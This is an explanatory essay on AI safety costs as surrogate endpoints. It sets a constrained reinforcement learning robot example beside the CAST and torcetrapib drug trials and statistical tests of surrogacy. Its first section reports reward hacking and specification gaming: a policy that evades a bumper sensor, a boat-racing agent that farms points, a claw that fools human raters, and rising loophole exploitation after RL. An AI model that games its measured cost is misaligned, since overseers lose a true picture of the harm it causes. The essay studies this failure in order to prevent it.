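# Safety costs in AI as surrogate endpoints, and how optimization exploits them

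## Safety costs in AI and surrogate endpoints in medicine

A safety cost is a numerical measure of harm that developers train or select an AI system to keep low. It might count a robot's collisions or score how harmful a chatbot's answer is. This measure can differ from true harm, which is the bad outcome people want to prevent, whether or not anything measures it. For example, a sensor can miss a collision, and a cost model (a neural network that has learned from human judgments to score harmful answers) can misjudge a sentence.

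Medical researchers have used such stand-ins for decades. They call them surrogate endpoints, which are measurements like blood pressure or tumor size that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as survival. Some worked well, but others badly misled doctors. In the most famous case, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack tripled the death rate. Over those decades, researchers have had time to learn which surrogates to trust by counting deaths.

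### Reward, cost and budget

Safety costs are usually defined within the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse is at each moment in some state, which includes where it stands, what it holds and where the people are. It takes an action, such as turning or speeding up, which leads with some probability to a new state. This model is called a Markov decision process because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Each step also yields a reward, such as one point per parcel delivered. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

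A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at every step, the cost, and keeps it in a separate account. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to work by Altman from 1999. For the robot, the cost could be one point each time its bumper sensor registers a contact. The designer sets a cost budget, written d, and asks for this:

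maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Here E[...] means the average, over many runs, of the total reward or cost per run. Most versions give later steps slightly less weight. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the budget. Researchers still start from this formula, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) uses it unchanged.

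The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the standard reason for limiting collisions with a budget instead of deducting a fixed number of points for each one. If a collision loses the agent 100 points, the agent may still choose to collide when it expects more reward elsewhere, or when the designer got the scale wrong.

Training algorithms, however, want a single number to improve. The Lagrange multiplier, written λ, supplies one by turning the limit back into a fine, but a fine whose size adjusts itself:

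score = E[reward] − λ × (E[cost] − d)

Each unit of cost over the budget lowers the score by λ. Training alternates between improving the policy against the current score and changing λ by a small multiple of E[cost] − d, without letting λ fall below zero. As a result, λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget. Bista calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation." According to Wachi and colleagues, this method became so popular because reward and cost are both sums over the same run, so a weighted mix of the two is also such a sum, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can optimize it.

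With this method, the policy can exceed the budget while λ is still adjusting, and the two can oscillate. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such methods bound the cost only on average, so a single run may go far over. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven ways of writing the constraint, some of them stricter, requiring the limit to hold in every run or at every step. But all seven limit only what the designer specified as unsafe. If the bumper sensor misses some contacts, even a guarantee that holds with probability one covers only the contacts the sensor detects.

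### Surrogate and true endpoints

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, provides the standard definition in American drug regulation. It defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions ..." The true endpoint is that outcome itself, such as a death, a fracture, or a stroke. The glossary also grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong scientific rationale but not enough clinical data to validate it, and a candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

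Surrogate endpoints are attractive because they make trials shorter and smaller, as *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) explains. For example, a tumor shrinks or grows long before enough patients have died to compare two treatments. The paper sets two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the true endpoint, and the treatment's effect on it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on the true endpoint. The paper warns that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" because people tend to check the correlation and assume the second requirement is met.

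Their example is tumor shrinkage as a surrogate for survival in trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. Patients whose tumors shrink on these drugs live longer than patients whose tumors do not. But across 24 randomized trials, Ritchie and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89) between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival. DeMets and colleagues describe several reasons these effects may differ. The surrogate may not lie on the causal path from disease to death. It may lie on that path while the drug also acts on the disease along another, for instance over a longer period than the trial measures. Or the drug may have side effects unrelated to the tumor that affect survival. They add that a surrogate that is valid for one drug or class of drugs may not be valid for another, so what doctors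 learned about tumor shrinkage under chemotherapy may not hold for checkpoint inhibitors.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this framework to AI products. A change to the system, such as a new prompt or a different model, takes the role of a clinical trial. The score on an offline test is the surrogate, and what happens once people use the product is the true endpoint. Schultzberg's outcomes are ordinary product measures, such as whether a support agent resolved the customer's problem, but the same mapping works for safety. The drug corresponds to the model change, the surrogate endpoint to the safety cost, and the true endpoint to true harm. "Intervention" can mean either the drug or the model change.

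### Three policies and a faulty meter

Suppose training the warehouse robot can end in one of three policies, and the budget is an average of 0.10 recorded contacts per trip. True harm is the number of contacts with people per trip, recorded or not. Policy A is careful and policy B is hasty. Policy C is the fastest and drives with its arm raised, so it brushes people mostly above the height of the bumper sensor.

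| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | True harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 25 | Score at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 | 5.5 | −2 |
| C | 9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 9 | 10.25 | 14 |

Leave C out for a moment. For A and B the sensor is accurate, and the machinery does its job. A scores 5 + 0.02λ and B scores 8 − 0.10λ, so B leads while the penalty is small and A overtakes it once λ passes 25. (A robot that may choose at random could also run B on one trip in six and A on the rest. That earns 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 0.10, which shows rather well what a budget "on average" permits.)

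With C back in the comparison, its score is 9 + 0.05λ, which beats A by 4 + 0.03λ and B by 1 + 0.15λ. Both leads are positive when λ is zero and grow as λ rises, so C wins at every penalty weight. C hits people at three times the rate the budget was meant to allow, but nothing in the training records would look wrong. It has the highest reward and the lowest recorded cost of the three, and because it is under budget, the update rule pushes λ down to zero and the penalty disappears.

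Tightening the budget from 0.10 to 0.09, or to 0.06, does not change which policy wins, because C qualifies under any budget above 0.05. But a budget below 0.08 excludes A, the only policy whose real harm was within the original limit. Below 0.05, no policy qualifies.

The problem here is the sensor, not the optimizer. If the sensor had recorded all of C's contacts, C would have scored 9 − 0.20λ, falling behind B once λ passed 10 and behind A once λ passed about 18. But a careful engineer could have missed the problem, because testing the sensor on policies A and B beforehand would have shown perfect agreement between recorded and real contacts.

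### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of it, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A cost is a reward with a minus sign, so the definition fits the robot. C has a lower recorded cost than A (0.05 against 0.08) but a higher true harm (0.30 against 0.08). If only A and B were available, cost and harm would not rank them in opposite orders.

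Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on small omissions. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms overall. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms.

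Their main theorem is that, if policies may mix their actions at random in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. The definition is deliberately strict. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, even if training would never move from one to the other. For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards exist. Skalse and colleagues leave open when a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimization.

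Researchers studying reward hacking mostly look for faults in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward, and it assumes that the constraints themselves are sound. Policy C has the opposite problem, because its reward counts parcels accurately but the constraint fails.

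The broader principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also favors cases where the noise raised the score; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme cases where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to change the proxy without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims responds to the choice of proxy, as in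 the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

These often occur together, and policy C fits more than one. The damage depends partly on how the measurement errors are distributed. According to results collected in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), hard optimization stays useful when extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme measurement errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm.

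### What training adds that a drug lacks

A drug can improve a surrogate endpoint while harming the patient in a way nobody measured. The harm is an accidental result of the drug's chemistry, which doesn't depend on whether the trial measures tumor size or survival. A company can test many compounds and advance the ones that improve the surrogate most, but this selection doesn't change the compounds themselves.

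Training a policy is a search in which every update moves the policy toward whatever scores better on the recorded numbers. If exploiting a gap in the measurement improves the score, the updates lead the policy to exploit it, even without any intent to do so. Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches in this way. In practice, training produces policies like policy C, which was simply listed as an option in the three-policy example.

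*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, many of which involve an AI exploiting the measure it was trained on. In one, researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's score as the reward. The agent learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by about 20 percent on average. In another, researchers trained a policy to control a robot claw, using people's judgments of which video clips looked more like grasping an object. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Unlike these agents, a drug does not adapt to the measurements used to evaluate it.

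There is some evidence of the same effect in language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark that compared DeepSeek's V3 with R1-Zero, a version of V3 with further reinforcement learning. V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one model family under one test protocol.

A penalty can close such a gap when the designer knows where it is. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a bin, and a simple sensor that counted cells not reading as dirty. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. When trained on the sensor alone, it scored 23 and delivered no dirt. Osei then penalized each use of the rug and ending a run while still carrying dirt. The agent trained with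 these penalties also scored 23 on the sensor, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four patches.

The fix worked because, in this small environment, the cost always equals the gap between the sensor's gain and real deliveries. Half of each training batch also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which makes it hard to say how much the penalty did by itself. Osei could also write down both ways of cheating in advance, whereas the designer of the warehouse robot, who has not thought of the raised arm, cannot assign a cost to it.

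*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide. It also notes that this does not mean every proxy turns harmful under pressure. For the warehouse, validation would mean running policies that have already trained against the bumper sensor and checking its readings against a count made by a person in the aisle.

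## Heart drugs that improved the measurement and raised the death rate

In the late 1980s American cardiologists ran a check of this kind on two heart drugs already in wide use. They took patients in whom the drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, a warning sign, and counted how many died. More than twice as many died on the drugs as on placebo. In 2006 torcetrapib, a drug that improved patients' cholesterol, also turned out to raise their death rate, although researchers still disagree about why.

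### Why doctors wanted to suppress extra heartbeats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and can disturb the electrical signals that time each beat. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Patients often don't notice them, but *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that doctors feared they could turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm.

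The statistics fitted this fear. According to the trial's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), about 8 to 15 percent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, half of them suddenly. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that patients with frequent extra beats had a higher risk of death regardless of how well their hearts pumped, so the extra beats seemed to be more than a symptom of a weak heart.

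Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for more serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also prescribed them widely for mild ones. By the spring of 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. Earlier trials of such drugs were mostly small and found no significant benefit. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths, but they affect the heart in many other ways. A pilot study of 500 patients, completed in 1986, compared four drugs with a placebo and showed that doctors could adjust the doses and that patients would keep taking the pills. It was far too small to show whether the drugs affected survival. If its five groups were equal in size, even the death rates found later would have meant only three or four deaths in the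 placebo group and eight in a drug group.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. They had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and used a Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder, to see whether the extra beats subsided. *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that 2,309 patients had entered this stage by the end of March 1989, and that one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 percent. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to receive that drug or a placebo.

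Before randomization, a drug had already suppressed the surrogate, extra heartbeats, in every patient, including those then assigned to placebo. The groups therefore did not differ in how treatable their extra beats were. This design prevents a defender of the drugs from blaming any excess deaths on patients whose extra beats had persisted, as they could have if the researchers had randomized everyone.

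In April 1989 the trial's safety board found 56 deaths in the interim data among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, compared with 22 among 725 on placebo. The organizers stopped that part of the trial. The final analysis covers 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
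| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo, a ratio of 2.4. People often say that the drugs tripled the death rate, as Fleming and Powers (2012) do in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. This is about right for cardiac deaths alone (60 against 21, a ratio of 2.8) but too high for deaths from all causes. Some sources also still cite the preliminary ratios, 2.5 for all deaths and 3.6 for arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests combined. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* prints them beside the final patient numbers.

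The researchers also recorded fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks, chest pain, operations to restore blood flow, pacemaker implants, dangerous but nonfatal fast rhythms, and rhythm disturbances that the treatment seemed to provoke. None of these nonfatal events was more common on the drugs than on placebo. A doctor could have recorded every one of them and had no reason to suspect the treatment until patients began to die.

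Even the deaths might not have looked strange. A death rate of 8.3 percent over ten months is unremarkable if 8 to 15 percent of heart attack survivors normally die in the first year. This comparison is rough, because some patients joined the trial as late as two years after their heart attack. Only the placebo group showed that these particular patients should have had a much lower death rate.

Doctors had some warning from outside the trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. But the nonlethal events in CAST would not have strengthened that suspicion.

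### The third drug

The researchers went on testing the third drug, moricizine, in a revised trial, CAST-II. To select patients at higher risk, they required a heart attack within the past 90 days and a heart that pumped more weakly than the first trial had required (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They also gave some patients a placebo in the trial run before the main comparison, whereas everyone in the first trial had received an active drug at that stage.

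In the first two weeks of treatment, more patients died on moricizine than on placebo. Researchers could not have detected this under the original design, which had no placebo group in those weeks. They stopped CAST-II in August 1991, when they estimated the chance of ever showing a survival benefit at less than 8 percent.

The long-term results are much less clear. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40). So the evidence that moricizine kills comes from the first two weeks, and the later results show only that suppressing the extra beats had no clear benefit.

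A developer who has lowered a chatbot's safety cost might look for confirmation in other records, such as user complaints or flags from a second classifier. The CAST researchers had eight comparable records, and all of them looked fine. They discovered the drugs' harm by comparing deaths among patients taking the drugs with deaths among similar patients randomly assigned not to take them. A chatbot developer could do the equivalent by keeping the old version running for a random share of users and comparing the real harm that each version causes.

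### Torcetrapib

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. People with more cholesterol in low-density particles (LDL) tend to have more heart disease, and people with more in high-density particles (HDL) tend to have less. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into lower-density particles, so a drug that blocks CETP should raise HDL and lower LDL, improving both surrogates.

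The case for such a drug was at least as strong as the case for suppressing extra beats. Rader (2007), in *Illuminating HDL*, traces the idea to the discovery that some people in Japan had extremely high HDL because of an inherited lack of CETP. *Obicetrapib*, a review of a newer drug of this class, reports that studies including one in Copenhagen found fewer cardiovascular events and deaths in people with common gene variants that weaken CETP. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* notes that blocking CETP in rabbits prevented atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries.

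Torcetrapib was the first of these drugs to reach a large trial, ILLUMINATE. The researchers enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease and gave them all atorvastatin, a statin, the standard type of drug for lowering LDL. They then randomly assigned half to add torcetrapib. They had planned to follow the patients for an average of 4.5 years, NEJM Clinician reports, but stopped in December 2006 after a median of 550 days.

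After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72.1 percent and their LDL had fallen by 24.9 percent, both large improvements in the surrogates. But the rate of major cardiovascular events (death from coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke, or a hospital stay for unstable chest pain) was 25 percent higher than on atorvastatin alone (confidence interval 9 to 44 percent), and the death rate from all causes was 58 percent higher (confidence interval 14 to 119 percent).

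Rader reports that deaths from cardiovascular causes rose by 40 percent and deaths from other causes doubled. Cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 on the comparison treatment, and all nine patients who died of infections were on torcetrapib. These numbers are small, but a drug for the arteries had no obvious reason to affect deaths from cancer or infection.

Among the patients who took torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose the most had fewer major cardiovascular events. Data from the treated patients alone would have suggested that raising HDL was working. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like this, where a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but still does harm. One possible explanation is that healthier patients responded more strongly to the drug. Fleming and Powers similarly caution that cancer patients whose tumors shrink may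 live longer because they were stronger to begin with.

Torcetrapib looked less promising on a measurement closer to the disease, the thickness of the carotid artery walls in the neck. Researchers measured this with ultrasound in two trials with about 1,650 patients in all. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that the drug made no significant difference on the main measure in either trial, and that a secondary measure got slightly worse in one of them. The researchers presented these results only after ILLUMINATE had stopped.

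### Was it the drug or the idea?

Torcetrapib clearly had an off-target effect, meaning that it acted on a part of the body other than the one its designers had in mind. Patients who took it had more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and their systolic blood pressure (the upper number) rose by an average of 5.4 mm Hg. Their blood also contained less potassium and more sodium. *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that blood pressure rose even in rats, which do not have CETP. The drug must therefore have raised it by a route other than CETP.

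It is harder to show that this effect killed people. Patients whose potassium fell more than the median were more likely to die, and Rader thinks the off-target effects probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths, partly because aldosterone also damages blood vessels directly. But American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. Both findings could be true if the hormone did the damage and blood pressure was a poor indicator of it. But both also come from sorting patients after the trial by how they had reacted to the drug, so randomization no longer guarantees that the groups compared were alike.

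Alternatively, blocking CETP may itself have been harmful. HDL carries cholesterol back to the liver, but CETP moves much of that cholesterol into other particles, which take it the rest of the way. Blocking CETP might therefore leave a lot of cholesterol in HDL because less of it is reaching the liver. Rader also suggests that changes to HDL might weaken the immune system, which could explain the deaths from infection and cancer, though this is speculative. The trial's investigators said the mechanism was unknown and did not rule out harm from CETP inhibition.

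*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that the off-target explanation is highly unlikely. It calculates that the lower LDL should have cut mortality by 25 percent and the higher HDL by 75 percent, but mortality rose by 25 percent, so side effects would have had to add about 125 percent. This calculation is weak because the 25 percent rise was in cardiovascular events, not deaths, and there was no good reason to expect each percent of extra HDL to prevent a percent of deaths. If raising HDL does little, most of the predicted benefit never existed, so side effects would not have needed to offset it.

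Later drugs in the class help separate the two explanations. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by 31 to 40 percent without changing LDL, but it did not reduce cardiovascular events, according to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*. It also did not raise blood pressure. In a trial of 1,623 patients, anacetrapib raised HDL by 138 percent and lowered LDL by 40 percent, with no sign of torcetrapib's side effects. From the events in that trial, *Safety of anacetrapib in patients with or at high risk* (2010) calculated a 94 percent probability that the drug would not cause the 25 percent increase in cardiovascular events seen with torcetrapib.

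In a later large outcome trial, evacetrapib also raised HDL and lowered LDL cholesterol but did not reduce cardiovascular events. In another, published in 2017, anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by about 9 percent, roughly the reduction expected from its effect on LDL and similar particles.

Something peculiar to torcetrapib probably caused most of the harm, since later drugs blocked CETP without a similar rise in deaths. *Beyond Body Weight* states this as settled, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence, especially for the deaths from cancer and infection. But the later drugs are also evidence against HDL as a surrogate. They raised HDL, more than doubling it in some cases, yet patients gained little or no benefit that lower LDL could not explain.

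### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures into four causal diagrams in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). Each diagram shows a different departure from the ideal case, in which the disease leads to the surrogate, the surrogate leads to the true endpoint, and the drug acts only along that path.

| What the diagram shows | What goes wrong |
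|---|---|
| The disease causes both the surrogate and the true endpoint, but the surrogate is not on the path between them | Improving the surrogate does not help the patient |
| The disease causes harm by several paths, and the drug affects only the one through the surrogate | The surrogate exaggerates the benefit |
| The drug works by a path that does not pass through the surrogate, or the surrogate is insensitive to its effect | The surrogate misses the benefit |
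| The drug also affects the true endpoint in a way that has nothing to do with the disease | The surrogate misses side effects, including fatal ones |

The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarizes a talk in which Fleming gave an example of a surrogate that is not on the causal path to the outcome. Among pregnant women with HIV, those with less virus have more CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and are less likely to infect their babies. A higher CD4 count therefore predicts a lower risk of infection, but a drug that raises the count without reducing the virus does not protect the baby.

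Whooping cough vaccines are probably an example of a treatment that works through several paths. In a Swedish trial that Fleming and Powers describe, one vaccine prevented 85 percent of cases and another prevented 58 percent. Yet the less effective vaccine produced the better response on two antibodies that researchers had treated as leading surrogates. Most likely, the more effective vaccine also provoked immune responses to other parts of the bacterium, which the two antibody tests did not measure.

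A surrogate can also make a good drug look useless. Gamma interferon reduced serious infections by 70 percent in patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, yet had no detectable effect on how well their cells killed bacteria. The researchers had considered using bacterial killing as the trial's main endpoint. Beta-blockers may be a similar case. Maloney notes that they improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra heartbeats, so judging heart drugs by those beats would have favored encainide and undervalued beta-blockers.

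Fleming placed encainide and flecainide under the last diagram, where the drug affects the patient in a way that the surrogate does not measure. This must be at least part of the explanation for the extra deaths. If extra beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless but not fatal, so the drugs must have had some harmful effect.

It is less certain what that effect was, and the final report called the mechanism unknown. The best clue is in *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, which compares patients by type of heart attack. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after a non-Q-wave heart attack, which tends to leave more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply, and by 1.7 after a Q-wave heart attack, which tends to leave a larger scar. This suggests that the drugs were most dangerous when part of the heart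 was short of blood.

Encainide and flecainide slow the heart's electrical signals by blocking sodium channels, and that same action may both suppress extra beats and make a heart starved of blood more likely to fail. If so, "off-target" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because the drugs were hitting the target their designers intended. This would also help explain why flecainide is still used for other patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of patients with rhythm disorders that arise above the ventricles. Survival over six years did not differ significantly between 236 patients treated with flecainide and 154 patients from a research clinic. The comparison was not randomized, so it is much weaker evidence than CAST.

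Torcetrapib fits two of the diagrams. Fleming and Powers class it with CAST because its effect on aldosterone was clearly off-target. But the disappointing results of dalcetrapib and evacetrapib suggest that HDL was also off the causal path, or at least that raising it by blocking CETP does not help. If blocking CETP itself did some of the harm, by keeping cholesterol from reaching the liver, torcetrapib fits neither diagram well, because it would have been making the disease worse while improving the surrogate.

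Other drugs have failed the same way. DeMets's *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* lists several, including one that increased bone density but also increased fractures. Fleming mentions milrinone and flosequinan, which made weak hearts pump better but increased deaths.

### What made cholesterol convincing

By the time torcetrapib was developed, cholesterol had a better record than most surrogates. Fleming recounts that in 50 trials of early treatments, such as diets, hormones and older drugs, LDL fell by about 10 percent with no overall effect on survival. Statins then lowered it by about 30 percent, and patients lived longer. A new drug that lowered LDL further and also raised HDL could reasonably be expected to do even better.

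Fleming calls this step bridging, and it carries the same risk as judging checkpoint inhibitors by what doctors learned about tumor shrinkage under chemotherapy. He and Powers add that bridging can be unsafe even when the new drug differs only in how much or how long it changes the surrogate. Torcetrapib had a side effect that statins don't have, raising aldosterone, so doctors could not have learned of this danger from the success of statins.

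A developer can make the same mistake with a safety cost. Suppose engineers have rewritten a chatbot's instructions many times, and real harm fell whenever the safety cost did. They might take this as evidence that it is safe to train the chatbot directly to lower that cost, even though training can change its behavior in many ways that new instructions would not.

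## Statistical tests of whether a surrogate can be trusted

The engineers in that example have seen a safety cost and real harm fall together, and they need to know how far they can rely on that pattern when they judge the next change. Statisticians have studied the medical version of this question since 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list more than thirty methods for evaluating surrogates and say that the list is incomplete. Most of the methods build on a handful of ideas, and a surrogate can pass a test based on any one of them and still mislead.

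### Prentice's criterion

The first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint appeared in April 1989, the same month CAST's safety board found the extra deaths. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reasoned that people want to test whether a drug affects the surrogate and treat the answer as if they had tested the true endpoint. So Prentice required that a test of the null hypothesis (that the treatment makes no difference) on the surrogate also be a valid test of the null hypothesis on the true endpoint. This criterion covers only whether there is an effect. Prentice considered also requiring information about the effect's size, but thought a yes-or-no criterion would be much easier to apply.

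To make the definition checkable, Prentice turned it into conditions on data. The original version uses death rates over time. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a simpler one for outcomes that either happen or don't. Write Z for the treatment a person receives, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. Then the two main conditions are:

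P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

Here P(T | S) is the probability of the true endpoint among people with a given value of the surrogate. Under the first condition, once you know someone's surrogate value, knowing their treatment gives no further information about their risk. This is unit-level surrogacy, which means that within one trial the surrogate accounts for the whole effect of the treatment. The second condition only requires the surrogate to carry some information about risk.

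The warehouse robot shows how the first condition can fail. On trips where the bumper sensor recorded no contact, the robot hit nobody under policies A and B, but under policy C it brushed someone about once in every four trips. Knowing the policy therefore greatly helps predict whether someone was hit, even after accounting for the sensor reading. The sensor is a valid surrogate for comparing A with B, but not for comparing either with C.

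Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments, as DeMets and colleagues also did much later. Records of how much people smoke might work as a surrogate in a trial comparing anti-smoking classes, but not in a trial of pills meant to prevent lung cancer.

Prentice also analyzed mammogram screening for breast cancer, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of waiting years to count deaths. For this surrogate to be valid, screened and unscreened women without an advanced cancer must have the same risk of dying from breast cancer, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumor. The risk must also be the same for screened and unscreened women who do have an advanced cancer. A very broad definition would make this unlikely, because screening could change the mix of mild and severe cases it includes.

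A developer faces the same difficulty when choosing the score above which a chatbot's answer counts as unsafe. If the threshold is high, some harmful answers fall below it, and a new model may produce more of them. If the threshold is low, the answers above it range from rude to dangerous, and a new model may produce fewer rude answers and more dangerous ones without changing the count.

### Why a better surrogate need not mean a better outcome

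If Prentice's first condition holds, the risk of the true endpoint depends only on the surrogate. Any treatment that affects the true endpoint must therefore also affect the surrogate.

But people who rely on surrogates reason in the opposite direction, from a change in the surrogate to a change in the outcome. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (Berger, 2004) showed that, "contrary to popular belief," the criterion does not justify this inference.

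The inference does work when the surrogate has only two values, good and bad, and the good one goes with a lower risk. In that case:

death rate = risk if bad − (risk if bad − risk if good) × share of patients with a good surrogate

Every extra patient with a good surrogate lowers the death rate by the same amount. With three values, the inference can fail. Imagine a cost model that scores each chatbot answer 1, 2 or 3, and a new model that replaces an old one:

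| Score | Chance that such an answer does harm | Share of old model's answers | Share of new model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 7% | 0% | 25% |

The average score falls from 2 to 1.5, but the share of harmful answers rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. Both of Prentice's conditions still hold, because a higher score always means a higher risk, and an answer with a given score is equally risky whichever model wrote it.

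If answers scoring 3 did harm 5 percent of the time instead of 7, the gains and losses would cancel exactly and harm would stay at 2 percent. Prentice added a third condition to exclude exact cancellation, remarking that the restriction would usually be harmless. But the condition requires only that the average risk change, so the table meets it even though the risk rises.

This matters for safety costs because a cost budget limits the average cost. When harm rises faster than the score, a model can meet the budget by making most answers slightly safer and a few much more dangerous. The developer in this example could have prevented this by averaging the estimated risks (1, 2 and 7 percent) instead of the scores (1, 2 and 3). The average cost would then have risen along with the harm. This requires good estimates of the risks, including those of the rare, highest-scoring answers.

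### The proportion explained

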